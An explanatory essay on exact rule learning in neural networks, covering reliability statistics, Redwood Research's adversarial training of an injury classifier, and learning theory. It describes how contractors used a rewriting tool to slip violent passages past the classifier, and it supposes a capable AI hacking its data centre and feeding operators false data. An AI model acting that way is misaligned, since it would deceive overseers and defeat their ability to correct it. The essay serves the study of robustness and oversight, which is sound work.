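# Whether neural networks can learn exact rules reliably, and whether that success carries over to harder behaviour

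## What does it mean for a network to learn a rule exactly?

Some tasks, such as addition, have a right answer for every input and a rule that produces it. To add two 20-digit numbers, a person writes one under the other, adds the digits column by column from the right, and carries a 1 whenever a column comes to ten or more. A child can learn this rule, and it works for every pair of numbers, including the vast majority that nobody has ever added. A programmer can write it in a few lines of code, which a computer will then follow without mistakes.

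Neural networks, the systems behind most of today's artificial intelligence, learn from examples instead of having rules written into them. Doing well on those examples doesn't guarantee that a network will do well on other inputs. *Exact learning* is learning that ends in correct behaviour on every valid input. Whether networks can achieve this is an old question. A further question is whether success at a task as simple as addition would help to make AI systems dependable at harder tasks, such as giving sound advice, where no program can check the answer.

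Researchers test neural networks on problems such as sums because mistakes are unambiguous, so they can count errors and look for causes without first arguing about the right answer. Nobody needs a neural network to do the sums themselves, and Raju and Netrapalli (2026) point out in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that language models can easily write code for problems of this kind.

### How a network learns to add

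A neural network is a long formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. An input goes in as a list of numbers, passes through several layers of arithmetic, and comes out as another list that represents the answer. To train a network on addition, an engineer supplies pairs of 20-digit numbers with their sums, but no instructions for carrying. In a method called gradient descent, a program measures how far the network's output is from the correct sum, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the gap, and makes those changes. After many thousands of rounds, the outputs on the training examples are mostly right.

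Almost all current language systems use a network called a transformer. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a single digit. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), a stack of further layers combines the vectors, and an output layer turns the result back into a token. The important step inside the stack is attention, which brings information from other positions in the text into the vector at a given position. The system then adds the new token to the end of the text and runs the network again to produce the next one.

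Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who maintains a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers, splits the addition into three parts. Attention pairs up the matching digits, small ordinary networks between the attention steps add each pair, and writing the answer one digit at a time passes the carry along. Carries run from right to left, but people write numbers from left to right, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. The contest lets entrants reverse the digits to avoid this problem.

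A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, called its hidden state, at each step. If it is adding two numbers and reads them column by column from the right, the hidden state only has to record whether there is a carry from one column to the next.

A large language model is a transformer with billions of weights that is first trained to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples picked for a purpose, such as ten thousand additions. They can also apply reinforcement learning with a program as grader. The model produces its own answers, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the kinds of output that were marked right more likely. This method requires a way to check answers, which for addition takes a single line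 of code, but it doesn't require anyone to write example answers.

A network may be able to represent a rule without being able to learn it. Papailiopoulos therefore keeps two separate lists of entries. One list has networks that a general training algorithm produced. The other has networks whose weights someone set by hand, which prove that a transformer of that size can represent addition but leave open whether gradient descent would find such weights.

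### Tasks with a checker and tasks without one

In an *exact rule task*, every valid input has a definite set of correct answers that a short program can check. Adding two 20-digit numbers is one example, and following a stated output format is another. If the instruction is to reply in exactly five lines, each starting with a date, many replies are correct, but a program can still check each one.

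An *open-ended task* is one where no short program can check whether the behaviour is correct. Examples include advising someone on whether to leave a job and continuing a story so that nobody in it comes to harm. Searching the story for words like "killed" and "injured" would miss a child left outside on a winter night.

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Beyond Statistical Learning*. They argue that reasoning tasks have clear rules, so a well-formed question has a well-defined set of correct responses, whereas in tasks such as image and speech recognition, only the data define the solution. They also concede that problems in everyday language are rarely fully specific, which makes the distinction less clear.

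Some parts of a written refund policy can be checked exactly, while others take judgment. The order record shows whether an item was delivered, but deciding whether the customer agreed to the return before the system issued it means interpreting a conversation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of work. A language model plays a shop's service agent, with a policy document and tools for changing the order database, and a second language model plays the customer. At the end, a program checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent's messages contain certain required facts, such as the refund amount. To make this possible, Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that the policy allowed only one outcome, and reran the tasks until they were satisfied that no ambiguity remained. Real customers' requests are not prepared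 this way. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that the program can miss violations. If an agent issues the right return without asking the customer to confirm, it has broken the policy but still passes.

The gap can cost money outside the laboratory. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists *Moffatt v. Air Canada* among recent AI failures. In that case, an airline's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. The fare rules were presumably definite enough, but no short program could check a free-form conversation against them.

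### Average case, worst case and nines

Learning a rule exactly means getting every input right, so it depends on a network's *worst-case performance*, which is its error on the input it handles worst. Ordinary training improves *average-case performance*, which is the error rate on inputs drawn at random from some source. In training, that source is the *training distribution*, which determines what kinds of input the network sees and how often.

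Average-case performance can be very high even when a network has not learned the rule exactly. For example, a network that adds numbers might decide whether a carry enters a column by checking only the six columns to its right, and assume there is no carry if those don't settle the matter. This is a *shortcut*, a pattern that gives right answers on the training distribution but is not the rule. It fails only when a carry has to travel through six or more columns in a row, in each of which the two digits add up to nine. With random 20-digit numbers, that happens about once in 160,000 additions, but this still leaves roughly 6 × 10^34 pairs on which the network fails. One such pair is 55555555555555555555 + 44444444444444444445, where the correct answer is a 1 followed by twenty zeros and the network produces thirteen nines followed by seven zeros.

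Engineers often count reliability in "nines". A system that is right 99% of the time has two nines, one that is right 99.9% of the time has three, and each further nine cuts failures to a tenth. The imaginary adder has five. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who spent about five years at Tesla, described a "march of nines" in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, saying that each nine takes about as much work as the one before it. If so, adding nines never makes a network exact, since a network with fifty nines may still be wrong about something.

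The number of nines also depends on what counts as a single trial. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Kevin Kelly, on his website The Technium, counts by the mile and gets eight nines. The forum post *Humans are very reliable agents* starts from the same accident rate, assumes 100 decisions per mile, and gets ten. Readers of the post objected that most of a driver's mistakes are harmless because the driver has time to correct them, and that the people who design roads and cars deserve some of the credit. Both objections seem right, because the rate of fatal accidents doesn't measure how often drivers make mistakes. In aviation the unit is the hour, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the American regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

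Addition has the same ambiguity. If a network gets each digit of the answer right 99.9% of the time, and errors at different digits are independent, it gets a 21-digit answer entirely right only about 98% of the time.

### What a test can establish

A network that gets all 3,000 of a tester's random additions right may still have a nonzero error rate. If that rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 3,000 tests, that is 0.1%. So a network that fails once in a thousand additions would still pass the whole test about one time in twenty, and at the usual 95% confidence the tester can rule out only error rates above about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

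Doctors use the 3/n rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing medical evidence, recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* notes that surgeons can still encounter a complication that has not occurred in their own operations. The rule gives the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data, and the true rate can be far lower.

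Each additional nine of accuracy therefore requires ten times as many tests without a failure. A tester needs three million correct additions in a row to support a claim of six nines (99.9999% accuracy). The imaginary adder with the six-column shortcut would pass a test of 3,000 random sums about 98% of the time.

Random testing can't show that a network has learned a rule exactly. Raju and Netrapalli note that in principle one could run a model on every possible input of a fixed length, but there are about 10^40 pairs of 20-digit numbers, and at a billion additions per second this would take some twenty trillion times the age of the universe. If the rule is meant to hold for numbers of any length, there are infinitely many inputs. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) observes that success on a finite test then leaves the question open. A proof about the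 network itself could settle whether it has learned the rule.

Testers can catch more failures by choosing some inputs deliberately instead of relying only on random ones. Papailiopoulos's contest checks each entry on 10,000 random pairs of numbers and 10 edge cases, including the longest possible chains of carries. The edge cases would expose the six-column shortcut, which the random pairs would probably miss. But chosen inputs guard only against failures that someone anticipated. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a five-parameter adder, designed by an AI research agent, that got all 10,010 sums right. By the rule of three, 10,000 random tests without an error are still consistent with an error rate of up to 0.03%, so any stronger claim has to be based on the adder's design.

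The rule of three also has conditions. The tests must be independent draws from the same source as the inputs in actual use, and the tester must have settled what counts as a failure, such as whether a sum written with commas is correct. More generally, Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. Most language model set-ups pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Yao and colleagues therefore measure the chance that a model succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If each attempt is independent and has a 90% chance of success, a model will succeed eight times in a row about 43% of the time.

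### What might carry over

Whether a network can learn an exact rule is a separate question from whether that success helps with open-ended tasks. Someone might build a flawless adder using methods that are useless for anything else. The five-parameter design, for example, relies on a position signal that repeats every 11 places, evidently to suit 10-digit numbers with one symbol between them, and it is hard to see how that could help a network apply a refund policy. Conversely, a training technique might raise a network's accuracy on addition from 99% to 99.9999%, never make it exact, and still be what the builders of an advice system need.

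*Transfer* is a gain on one kind of task that comes from work on another. The word covers several things that need different evidence.

Researchers may transfer a *method* from one network to another. In adversarial training, for example, they search for inputs on which a network fails, train it on those, and repeat. They might use addition to work out how to run the search and when to stop, then apply the same procedure to a different network that writes stories, which need not have been trained on addition. To test whether the method has transferred, they can train story networks with and without it and compare them.

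A *skill* transfers when learning one task makes the same network better at another. For example, a language model trained on long additions may get better at keeping track of intermediate results, which might help it plan a budget or follow a legal argument. To test this, we can measure the model on the other task before and after the training, and compare its improvement with that of a copy trained for the same amount of time on something else.

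Transfer of *behaviour* concerns what a model does, given what it is able to do. A customer-service model may have the skill to quote and apply the refund policy but still break it when a customer pleads. If its developers fine-tune it to follow output formats strictly, and it then also follows the refund policy under pressure, a behaviour has transferred. But the model may instead have learned only to produce five lines starting with a date, and customers may be able to persuade it to break the policy as easily as before.

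## Why might reliable learning of simple rules help with harder behaviour?

Some AI safety researchers have worked on teaching neural networks simple rules reliably, hoping to transfer a method to systems whose failures matter. The argument for this has five steps.

1. Some failures are so costly that a powerful AI system must avoid them every time.
2. Ordinary training improves average-case performance, which can leave rare failures in place.
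3. On an exact rule task, a short program can detect every failure, so experiments are fast and cheap.
4. If researchers can't make networks reliable on simple rules, they will hardly make them reliable on anything harder.
5. Whatever does make networks reliable on simple rules may work on harder behaviour too.

The claims about serious failures, ordinary training and easy checking are fairly secure. The claim that failure on simple rules suggests failure on everything else is less secure than it looks. The argument depends mostly on the hope that a technique that works on simple rules would also work on harder behaviour, which only experiments can test.

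### Failures that must not happen even once

Daniel Ziegler led the adversarial training team at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). In 2022 he told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that a very intelligent system with any influence over the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions. He thought a low rate of recoverable failures might be acceptable.

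*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical developer who can pay people to examine only a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the system produces hundreds of millions in use. A system that fails once in 100,000 outputs would probably pass this check but still fail about a thousand times in every 100 million.

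The forum post *Humans are very reliable agents*, by alyssavance, applies similar reasoning to ordinary products. She argues that self-driving cars had fallen so far behind language and image systems by 2022 because the usual tests measure average-case performance, whereas a car has to match people's worst-case performance. She had also worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, where the developers didn't let the language model generate any text and people approved every line in advance. McDonald's serves about 70 million people a day, and she guesses that a worker abusing a customer makes the news about once a year. If one such incident in ten gets a story, a model would have to offend no more than one customer in 2.5 billion to match the staff.

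Readers disputed the comparison. Ivan Vendrov replied that labelling images accurately is different from avoiding catastrophe, because a driver who doesn't understand what is ahead can slow down. Another reader, Bucky, pointed to a selection effect, in that tasks people could not do reliably would not exist or would be less demanding. A third, gwern, noted that the post's figures for gun safety leave out suicides and homicides. The author answered that intentional killing is more like misalignment, where a system pursues the wrong aim, than like error.

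These objections weaken the estimates more than the conclusion. People get much of their reliability from caution and well-designed surroundings, so an AI system might not need ten nines in every decision. But when a failure can't be undone, caution also has to work every time.

Ziegler and colleagues describe two ways a failure can survive ordinary training. The system may be used on inputs that differ from its training data, or the failure may be too rare to turn up in training. The imaginary adder that looks only six columns back has the second problem. György and colleagues go further and blame statistical training itself for the unsound reasoning of current systems.

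### What a checker makes possible

Showing that a network is 99.9999% reliable takes three million tests. A computer can check that many sums in seconds, but the tests are expensive when people have to judge every output. Redwood's contractors looked for injuries in short pieces of fiction, at a cost of about $10,000 for 30,000 pieces. At that price, three million tests would cost about a million dollars, and the developers would have to pay again whenever they retrained the network.

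A checker also lets a program search for failures automatically. Software that changes a few digits in a sum can recompute the right answer, but if it changes a few words in a violent story until a filter no longer flags it, someone still has to read the result to see whether anybody gets hurt. Redwood ran into this problem when it tried several automated attacks. A second model that could reliably recognize injuries would solve it, but, as Ziegler told Filan, Redwood should then have used that model as the filter.

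Ziegler also raised the concern that researchers with an automatic checker may be tempted to call it far more often than they could in a realistic setting. A technique that needs a billion checks might produce a flawless adder but be useless where each check takes a minute of a person's time. The automatic checker makes experiments on simple rules easier to run, but it could also make their results harder to transfer unless researchers limit how often they use it.

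Earlier experience gives some support to the claim that trouble on simple tasks predicts trouble elsewhere. Willison (2024) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini on attempts to protect image classifiers against small, deliberate changes to a picture. The goal was simple, because the correct label stayed the same, and failures were easy to find in principle, but researchers still had great difficulty developing effective defences. The many ways to get a language model to answer a question it has refused reminded Carlini of this difficulty. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an even simpler case, in which a network learned to tell points on two spheres apart and was almost always right, but still made errors that an adversary could find.

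A task that is simple for a program may not be simple for a network. A language model is trained on many descriptions of stabbings and comparatively few 20-digit sums, so recognizing a stabbing may well be easier for it than working out such a sum. Failure on addition could then reflect something peculiar to arithmetic, and wouldn't show that networks can't be reliable at other tasks.

### The injury project

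In 2021, Redwood deliberately started with an open-ended task rather than simple rules. The task was to continue a story without introducing any injury to a character. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a future system must never cause. Ziegler told Filan that researchers would eventually have to deal with tasks that nobody can formally specify, and that leaving them out might hide real difficulties.

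The system used a language model with 2.7 billion weights, fine-tuned on fan fiction, to read three sentences of a story and write a fourth. A second, smaller network, the classifier, then read all four and scored, from 0 to 100%, how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury. If the score was above a set threshold, the system threw the sentence away and drew another from the language model until one passed. A catastrophic failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

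Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on 166,210 passages that contractors had labelled, about a tenth of which contained injuries. They then carried out three rounds of adversarial training, each with a different way of finding failures:

- Contractors wrote passages by hand that described an injury but scored below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3, a larger language model, paraphrased the contractors' passages. The researchers kept paraphrases that still got past the classifier and had people label them, which added 12,514 examples.
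- Contractors rewrote violent passages with the help of a software tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score, and when a contractor clicked on a word, it listed possible replacements in order of how much each would lower the score. This gave another 4,904 examples.

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed as many ordinary passages as they added, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data and not the amount. They also kept the adversarial passages that contractors had labelled harmless.

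The failures could be subtle. In one passage that got past the original classifier, a character insists he is fine, and his companion responds by pointing out that he has only one hand.

To measure ordinary performance, the researchers collected 100,033 new passages without selecting for violence. Of these, 2,447 contained an injury, so the failure rate with no filter was about 2.4%. The researchers then set the strictest threshold that would not noticeably spoil the stories, roughly 0.2%, which meant the system rejected a sentence unless the classifier scored it as almost certainly harmless. With this threshold, the original classifier, before any adversarial training, missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries. This reduced failures from about 2,400 to about 2 per 100,000 passages.

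The rate among sentences that the complete system produced was a little higher, at an estimated 0.003%, because each time the system rejects a sentence and draws another, the classifier may wrongly accept the new one. This matches the 99.997% reliability that *Humans are very reliable agents* reports for Redwood's models. The strict threshold accounts for almost all of this reliability, since the classifier had not yet been trained on any adversarial examples.

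The threshold made the classifier reject about a quarter of harmless passages, but people comparing filtered sentences with unfiltered ones still preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would have meant no loss of quality. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so rejecting some of them does little harm. Ziegler agreed with Filan that such caution would probably reduce quality more on tasks where only a narrow range of outputs is acceptable. Addition is an extreme case because it has one right answer. An adder could decline to answer when its score is low, but it can't replace a doubtful sum with an equally good alternative. In this respect the exact rule task is harder than the open-ended one, which is another reason to doubt that failure on the first implies failure on the second.

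Adversarial training had no measurable benefit on ordinary passages. The classifiers from the three rounds missed 3, 2 and 2 injuries. These counts are too small to show whether one classifier is better than another, because two misses in 100,033 passages are consistent with a true miss rate between about 0.2 and 7 per 100,000.

Deliberate attacks gave a clearer result. Ziegler and colleagues measured the average time contractors took to find one passage that the classifier misclassified. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

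| Classifier | Without the rewriting tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

So the time needed to find a failure roughly doubled. That is progress, but the system is still far from never failing. If each further campaign of this size doubled the time again, it would take six or seven more before a contractor with the tool needed a 40-hour week to find one failure, and later doublings might be harder to achieve than the first.

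### Redwood's reassessment

In September 2022 Redwood Research published a second look at the project, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. Its staff wrote that they had fallen well short of their target and regretted the positive tone of their first announcement. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures or eliminated blatant ones.

The paper had suggested some progress on blatant failures. A researcher rated ten passages per classifier without knowing which classifier each had got past, and those that got past the later classifiers seemed somewhat milder. But after publication, a member of staff spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a continuation that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and ends in nonsense about patrol vehicles. The classifier scored it at 0.10%, well below the threshold.

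In another follow-up test, Redwood took rewritten passages that it had kept out of training and applied an ordinary threshold of 50% instead of the strict 0.2%. The classifier labelled more than 99% of them harmless, although contractors had found injuries in about two-thirds, so it had hardly learned to recognize these injuries. The longer attack times must have come mostly from small increases in score, which were enough to cross 0.2% but far too small to reach 50%. The classifier may have learned a shortcut, in the sense used here. Redwood suspected that it had picked up telltale signs of text written by its attackers and gave that text higher scores, without necessarily getting better at anything else.

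The staff blamed several of their own choices. The classifier was small, with 304 million weights, and couldn't learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. They had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, so contractors wrote borderline cases, such as one where a character only hints that somebody's throat was slit the day before. The staff had also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the rewriting tool, which let contractors repeat a trick that worked instead of looking for new ones.

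For these reasons Redwood didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails. That seems fair, since a better-run attempt might have gone further. The project's faults also make it hard to tell which techniques are worth trying again.

### Failing by accident and failing competently

Redwood Research came to see a deeper problem with the choice of task: the classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a story. For example, a small network often can't work out what it means for someone to have only one hand left. A larger network would make fewer such mistakes, but that improvement would come from greater ability and would teach researchers little about alignment.

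The failures that most worried Redwood are ones that only a capable AI system could cause. For example, a system might hack into the data centre where it runs and feed the operators false data so that everything looks normal. A weak system couldn't do this, and no system is likely to do it by chance. Redwood's staff found it encouraging that a capable system can avoid this failure just by not attempting it, which doesn't require solving any difficult problem.

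They suggested that they could have brought the injury task closer to this situation by counting only injuries that the new sentence describes vividly, and by training the story-writing model itself to avoid them instead of filtering its output. A model too weak to describe an injury would then almost never fail. A model that did fail would have to know something about how people describe injuries, so it should be able to learn to leave them out. In the interview with Filan, Ziegler also said researchers should leave a safety margin by defining the real catastrophe narrowly and training the model to avoid a wider set of cases around it.

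A network that drops a carry in ordinary arithmetic has failed through incompetence, just like a classifier that fails to notice a missing hand. But we can also design exact rules that take skill to break. Suppose a model may write any text as long as it never puts a whole number above 1,000 directly before that number's square. A short program can check this. A model that knows no arithmetic will almost never break the rule, while one that can calculate squares can break it at any time and has to refrain. If the argument for simple rules is about preventing deliberate harm, tasks like this one test it better than addition does.

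### The turn to simple tasks

Redwood decided to continue with what Redwood Research called "simple automatically-checkable tasks". A short algorithm would define the catastrophe, and the model would have to avoid it on every possible input. Without contractors in the loop, the staff expected to learn much faster. They listed questions that they hoped to answer:

- What kinds of automatic search find failures in language models?
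- Does training on weak attacks protect a model against strong ones, or does it have to train on the worst failures?
- How often must researchers retrain the model, and could they manage with fewer but more varied batches of failures?
- Does any simple form of *relaxed* adversarial training work?

In relaxed adversarial training, the attacker may describe a kind of situation in which the model would fail, instead of producing an actual input. Filan quotes an example from the paper that shows why this might be necessary. An attacker inspects a model's weights and finds that it will misbehave whenever a certain scrambling function turns the input into a binary string starting with 80 zeros. The attacker knows exactly what triggers the misbehaviour, but would need about 10^24 guesses to find such an input.

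Redwood's staff expected that many of the answers to these questions about method would not transfer perfectly to more powerful systems. They hoped only that the answers would give them better-informed guesses to start from when working on those systems. Ziegler told Filan that the plan was to find out which attacks and training techniques worked well on toy tasks, then scale back up to more sophisticated ones.

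Redwood never reached that second stage. It tried several simple settings over some months, made less progress than it had wanted, and gave up the work. It does not appear to have published the results. Two of its researchers, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, looked back on this period in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* in 2026. Greenblatt recalled that he had also worked on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, without experimenting on an actual model, and that it "didn't go anywhere". Redwood moved on to studying how networks work internally, and later to AI control, which means preventing an AI system from doing serious damage even if it is trying to.

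Redwood's experience therefore leaves the most important step of the argument untested, because nobody took a technique from the simple tasks and tried it on injuries in stories. It is also weak evidence against the claim that such tasks give quick answers, since several months of work with automatic checking and no contractors to wait for did not produce a result worth building on.

Success on simple tasks might not have settled the matter either, because these tasks may lack the hard cases that make reliability difficult. A writer can hide an injury in a story in countless ways, such as through a missing hand or a remark about yesterday. Adding two 20-digit numbers seems to offer far fewer ways to go wrong, the most obvious being long chains of carries. A training method might fix every failure in addition only because there are so few kinds, and still not help with stories. On this view,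 failing on addition probably shows that a method is weak, but succeeding only shows that it can pass an easy test. The strength of this objection depends on whether simple rule tasks really have few hard cases, which researchers can investigate directly.

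## Can examples alone teach a network an exact rule?

Part of the answer depends on how much a set of examples can reveal about a rule, which can be studied without training a network. Two rules can agree on almost every input, and a learner can't tell which is right until it sees an input where they disagree. György and colleagues use this to prove that random examples can fail to teach even very simple rules. They conclude that developers should explicitly aim for exact learning and change their training methods accordingly.

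### Average loss and worst-case loss

Write θ for a network's weights, x for an input and y for a correct answer. The loss ℓ((x, y), θ) is a number that measures how far the network's output on x is from y. The simplest version, zero-one loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Ordinary training aims for a small expected loss,

L(θ) = E[ℓ((X, Y), θ)],

where the random pair (X, Y) comes from the training distribution. Nobody can average over all possible inputs, so the training program minimizes the average over n examples instead. For any fixed weights, the gap between the two averages shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

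For exact learning, György and colleagues replace the average over inputs with a supremum, which is the largest value or, if there is no largest, the limit that the values approach:

L\*(θ) = sup over all x of E[ℓ((x, Y), θ)].

The expectation is now only over Y, because a question may have several correct answers. If each input has one right answer and we use zero-one loss, L\* is 0 if the network is right on every input and 1 if it is wrong on any. The imaginary adder that looks only six columns back has an expected loss of about 0.000006 on random 20-digit numbers, but its L\* is 1.

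L\* is also the worst expected loss over all possible distributions of inputs. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so no distribution gives an expected loss above L\*. A distribution that always picks the same high-loss input can reach L\*, or come as close to it as we like. György and colleagues think this makes L\* the right objective for a general-purpose system, because its developers don't know what people will ask it.

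Statistical theory gives a strong guarantee for the expected loss. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose that some linear classifier with d inputs labelled n random examples, and that a learner finds any linear classifier that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most of the order of d·log(n/δ)/n. This bound holds for every source, even if the learner sees only a tiny fraction of the possible examples, but there is no such guarantee for L\*.

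### Two rules that random examples can't separate

A string of 100 random bits can be read as two whole numbers, with the first 50 bits forming left and the other 50 forming right. One rule outputs yes if left is at least right, and another outputs yes if left is greater than right. Both are linear classifiers that weight each bit by its place value, with negative weights for the bits of right, and compare the total with a threshold. Each rule outputs yes about half the time, and they disagree only when the two numbers are equal, which has probability 2^−50, or about one in 10^15.

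György and colleagues prove that with fewer than 2^49 random examples (about 5.6 × 10^14), every learner fails on at least one of these rules with probability at least 1/4. The chance that n examples include no equal pair is (1 − 2^−50)^n, which is at least 1 − n·2^−50. For n below 2^49, this is more than 1/2. Without an equal pair, both rules give the examples the same labels, so the learner has the same chance of producing any given answer under either rule. No answer is right for both rules, so the learner's probabilities of failing on each must add up to at least 1/2, and at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

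A trillion examples would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of including an equal pair. Each extra bit in the numbers doubles the number of examples needed, which is about 6 × 10^29 for two 100-bit numbers. In general, the number needed is at least 1/(2p), where p is the smallest probability that any two candidate rules disagree.

The training examples here come evenly from the whole input space, so gaps in the data, which developers often blame for such failures, aren't the cause. The proof covers any learner, so the shortcut isn't specific to neural networks.

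A learner that confuses "greater than" with "at least" still has fifteen nines of accuracy on random numbers, but the mistake matters if equal numbers are common in use. Suppose a bank's system has to approve a payment when the balance is at least the amount. Customers will often empty their accounts, which makes the two numbers equal, and a system that has learned "greater than" will reject every one of those payments.

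### Learners without a preference

A learner that always chooses "at least" when the examples fit more than one rule will still be right, by luck, whenever "at least" is the actual rule. György and colleagues show that common training methods can't rely on this kind of luck, because they are *symmetric*.

Training an ordinary fully connected network from random weights does not favour yes over no, or one input position over another. If we swap yes and no in all the training labels, gradient descent is as likely to produce the opposite predictor as it was to produce the original. If we instead shuffle the input positions the same way in every example, it is as likely to produce the original predictor with its input positions shuffled to match.

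Together, the two changes turn "left is at least right" into the other rule. Swapping the two numbers gives "right is at least left", and exchanging yes and no then gives "right is less than left". The network therefore has the same chance of failing on either rule, and this chance must be at least 1/4.

György and colleagues add that a similar result holds for transformers. A transformer distinguishes between positions, but initially not between the tokens 0 and 1. Exchanging every 0 and 1 reverses which number is larger, so this exchange can replace swapping the numbers.

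This neutrality is useful because a program that ignored its training data and always returned the rule "left is at least right" would be exact on this task but useless on every other. A system that has to understand ordinary language needs a flexible learner, which has more alternatives to rule out.

### Delays from gradient descent and its loss

Even when the examples determine the rule, gradient descent can take a very long time to find it. Language models usually train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. This loss never reaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights after the network gets every example right. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for linear classifiers, this continued training approaches the *maximum-margin classifier*, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples on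 both sides.

György and colleagues simulated this process on the number comparison, using a small set of examples for which the maximum-margin classifier is exactly the right rule. Training reached the rule, but so slowly that they plotted its progress on an exponential time scale.

With other examples, the maximum-margin boundary can be in the wrong place. In another simulation, György and colleagues drew examples at random from those closest to the boundary. The number of examples needed to learn the rule exactly grew exponentially with the length of the numbers.

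Training can also destroy a rule that a network already has. György and colleagues cite an example from Guy Van den Broeck, who started with a transformer whose weights solved a logic problem exactly. Further training on instances of the same problem could make it inexact. Training with zero-one loss would not have this effect, but that loss is very hard to optimize. A small change in the weights usually leaves every answer the same, so gradient descent has no useful gradient to follow.

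### Better examples and better questions

The lower bounds apply to random examples, but a teacher who knows the rule can choose more useful ones. A *teaching set* is a set of examples from which a given learner will find the right rule. György and colleagues prove that a maximum-margin classifier can learn any linear rule on d input bits from a teaching set of at most 2d + 2 examples. For the two 50-bit numbers, this is 202 examples instead of 5.6 × 10^14. Their construction fixes the boundary using d + 1 pairs of inputs close to it, with one input in each pair from either side. For the rule "left is at least right", a suitable pair would be (5, 5), labelled yes, and (5, 6), labelled no.

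A teaching set is specific to its learner. György and colleagues expect that a multilayer network trained on the same 202 examples would do very poorly, because so few examples leave it too many alternatives. More powerful learners need larger teaching sets, and computing the smallest one may be infeasible.

A learner can also ask questions. The term exact learning comes from Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s, which allows two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks for the right answer to an input it chooses. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample. If the learner proposes "left is greater than right" when the rule is "at least", the teacher has to return an equal pair, such as 7 and 7, and that one example rules out the proposed rule.

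Adversarial training is similar to a series of equivalence queries with an unreliable teacher. Angluin's teacher always finds a counterexample if one exists, but people or programs searching for one may find none even though the network is still wrong.

Another option is to build part of the rule into the network. For example, designers can force an adder to treat every column the same way, so that it doesn't have to learn separately that the tenth column works like the first. This leaves fewer alternative rules to rule out, though it also restricts what else the network can learn.

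Finally, the training data can include an execution trace, a record of the steps that lead to each answer. György and colleagues tried this on small logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts and rules, such as "frail" and "if frail then grumpy", and the network must decide whether another statement, such as "grumpy", follows. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that a network could be nearly perfect on puzzles from the random generator used in training and still do badly on puzzles from a different generator.

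György and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer on puzzles from one of two generators, with and without traces that listed each new fact as it followed from the rules. With traces, its accuracy was 100% on puzzles from that generator and 99.9% on puzzles from the other, much higher than without traces. They acknowledge that this is not exact learning. The test used a sample of 2,048 puzzles, so by the rule of three, even a perfect score would only rule out error rates above about 0.15%.

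### Gold's theorem

Traces also offer a way around an older and more general limit. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, start from a model of learning that E. Mark Gold proposed in 1967. A learner sees inputs with their correct outputs, one pair at a time, and every input eventually appears. After each example, it guesses a program. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct program and never changes it. A function is computable if some program gives the right output on every input, and Gold proved that no single learner can succeed on all computable functions.

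For any given learner, the proof constructs a function that the learner fails to learn. The function outputs 0 for one input after another until the learner proposes a program that predicts 0 for the next input too. The learner must eventually do this, because a function that outputs 0 from then on is computable, and the learner must be able to learn it. The function then outputs 1 for that next input, and the process repeats. A program can carry out these steps, so the function is computable, but the learner is wrong about it infinitely often. Papazov and colleagues point out that Gold's limit holds even if the learner can choose the inputs.

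The theorem is about a single learner for all computable functions, so it doesn't rule out learning addition. Papazov and Flammarion prove that a learner can succeed on any class of functions with a suitable limit on computing time. One such class contains every function that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This class includes column addition. The learner goes through possible programs, starting with the smallest, until it finds one that fits all the examples so far. Without a time limit, this search can get stuck, because a program that has not yet produced an output may be slow or may never finish.

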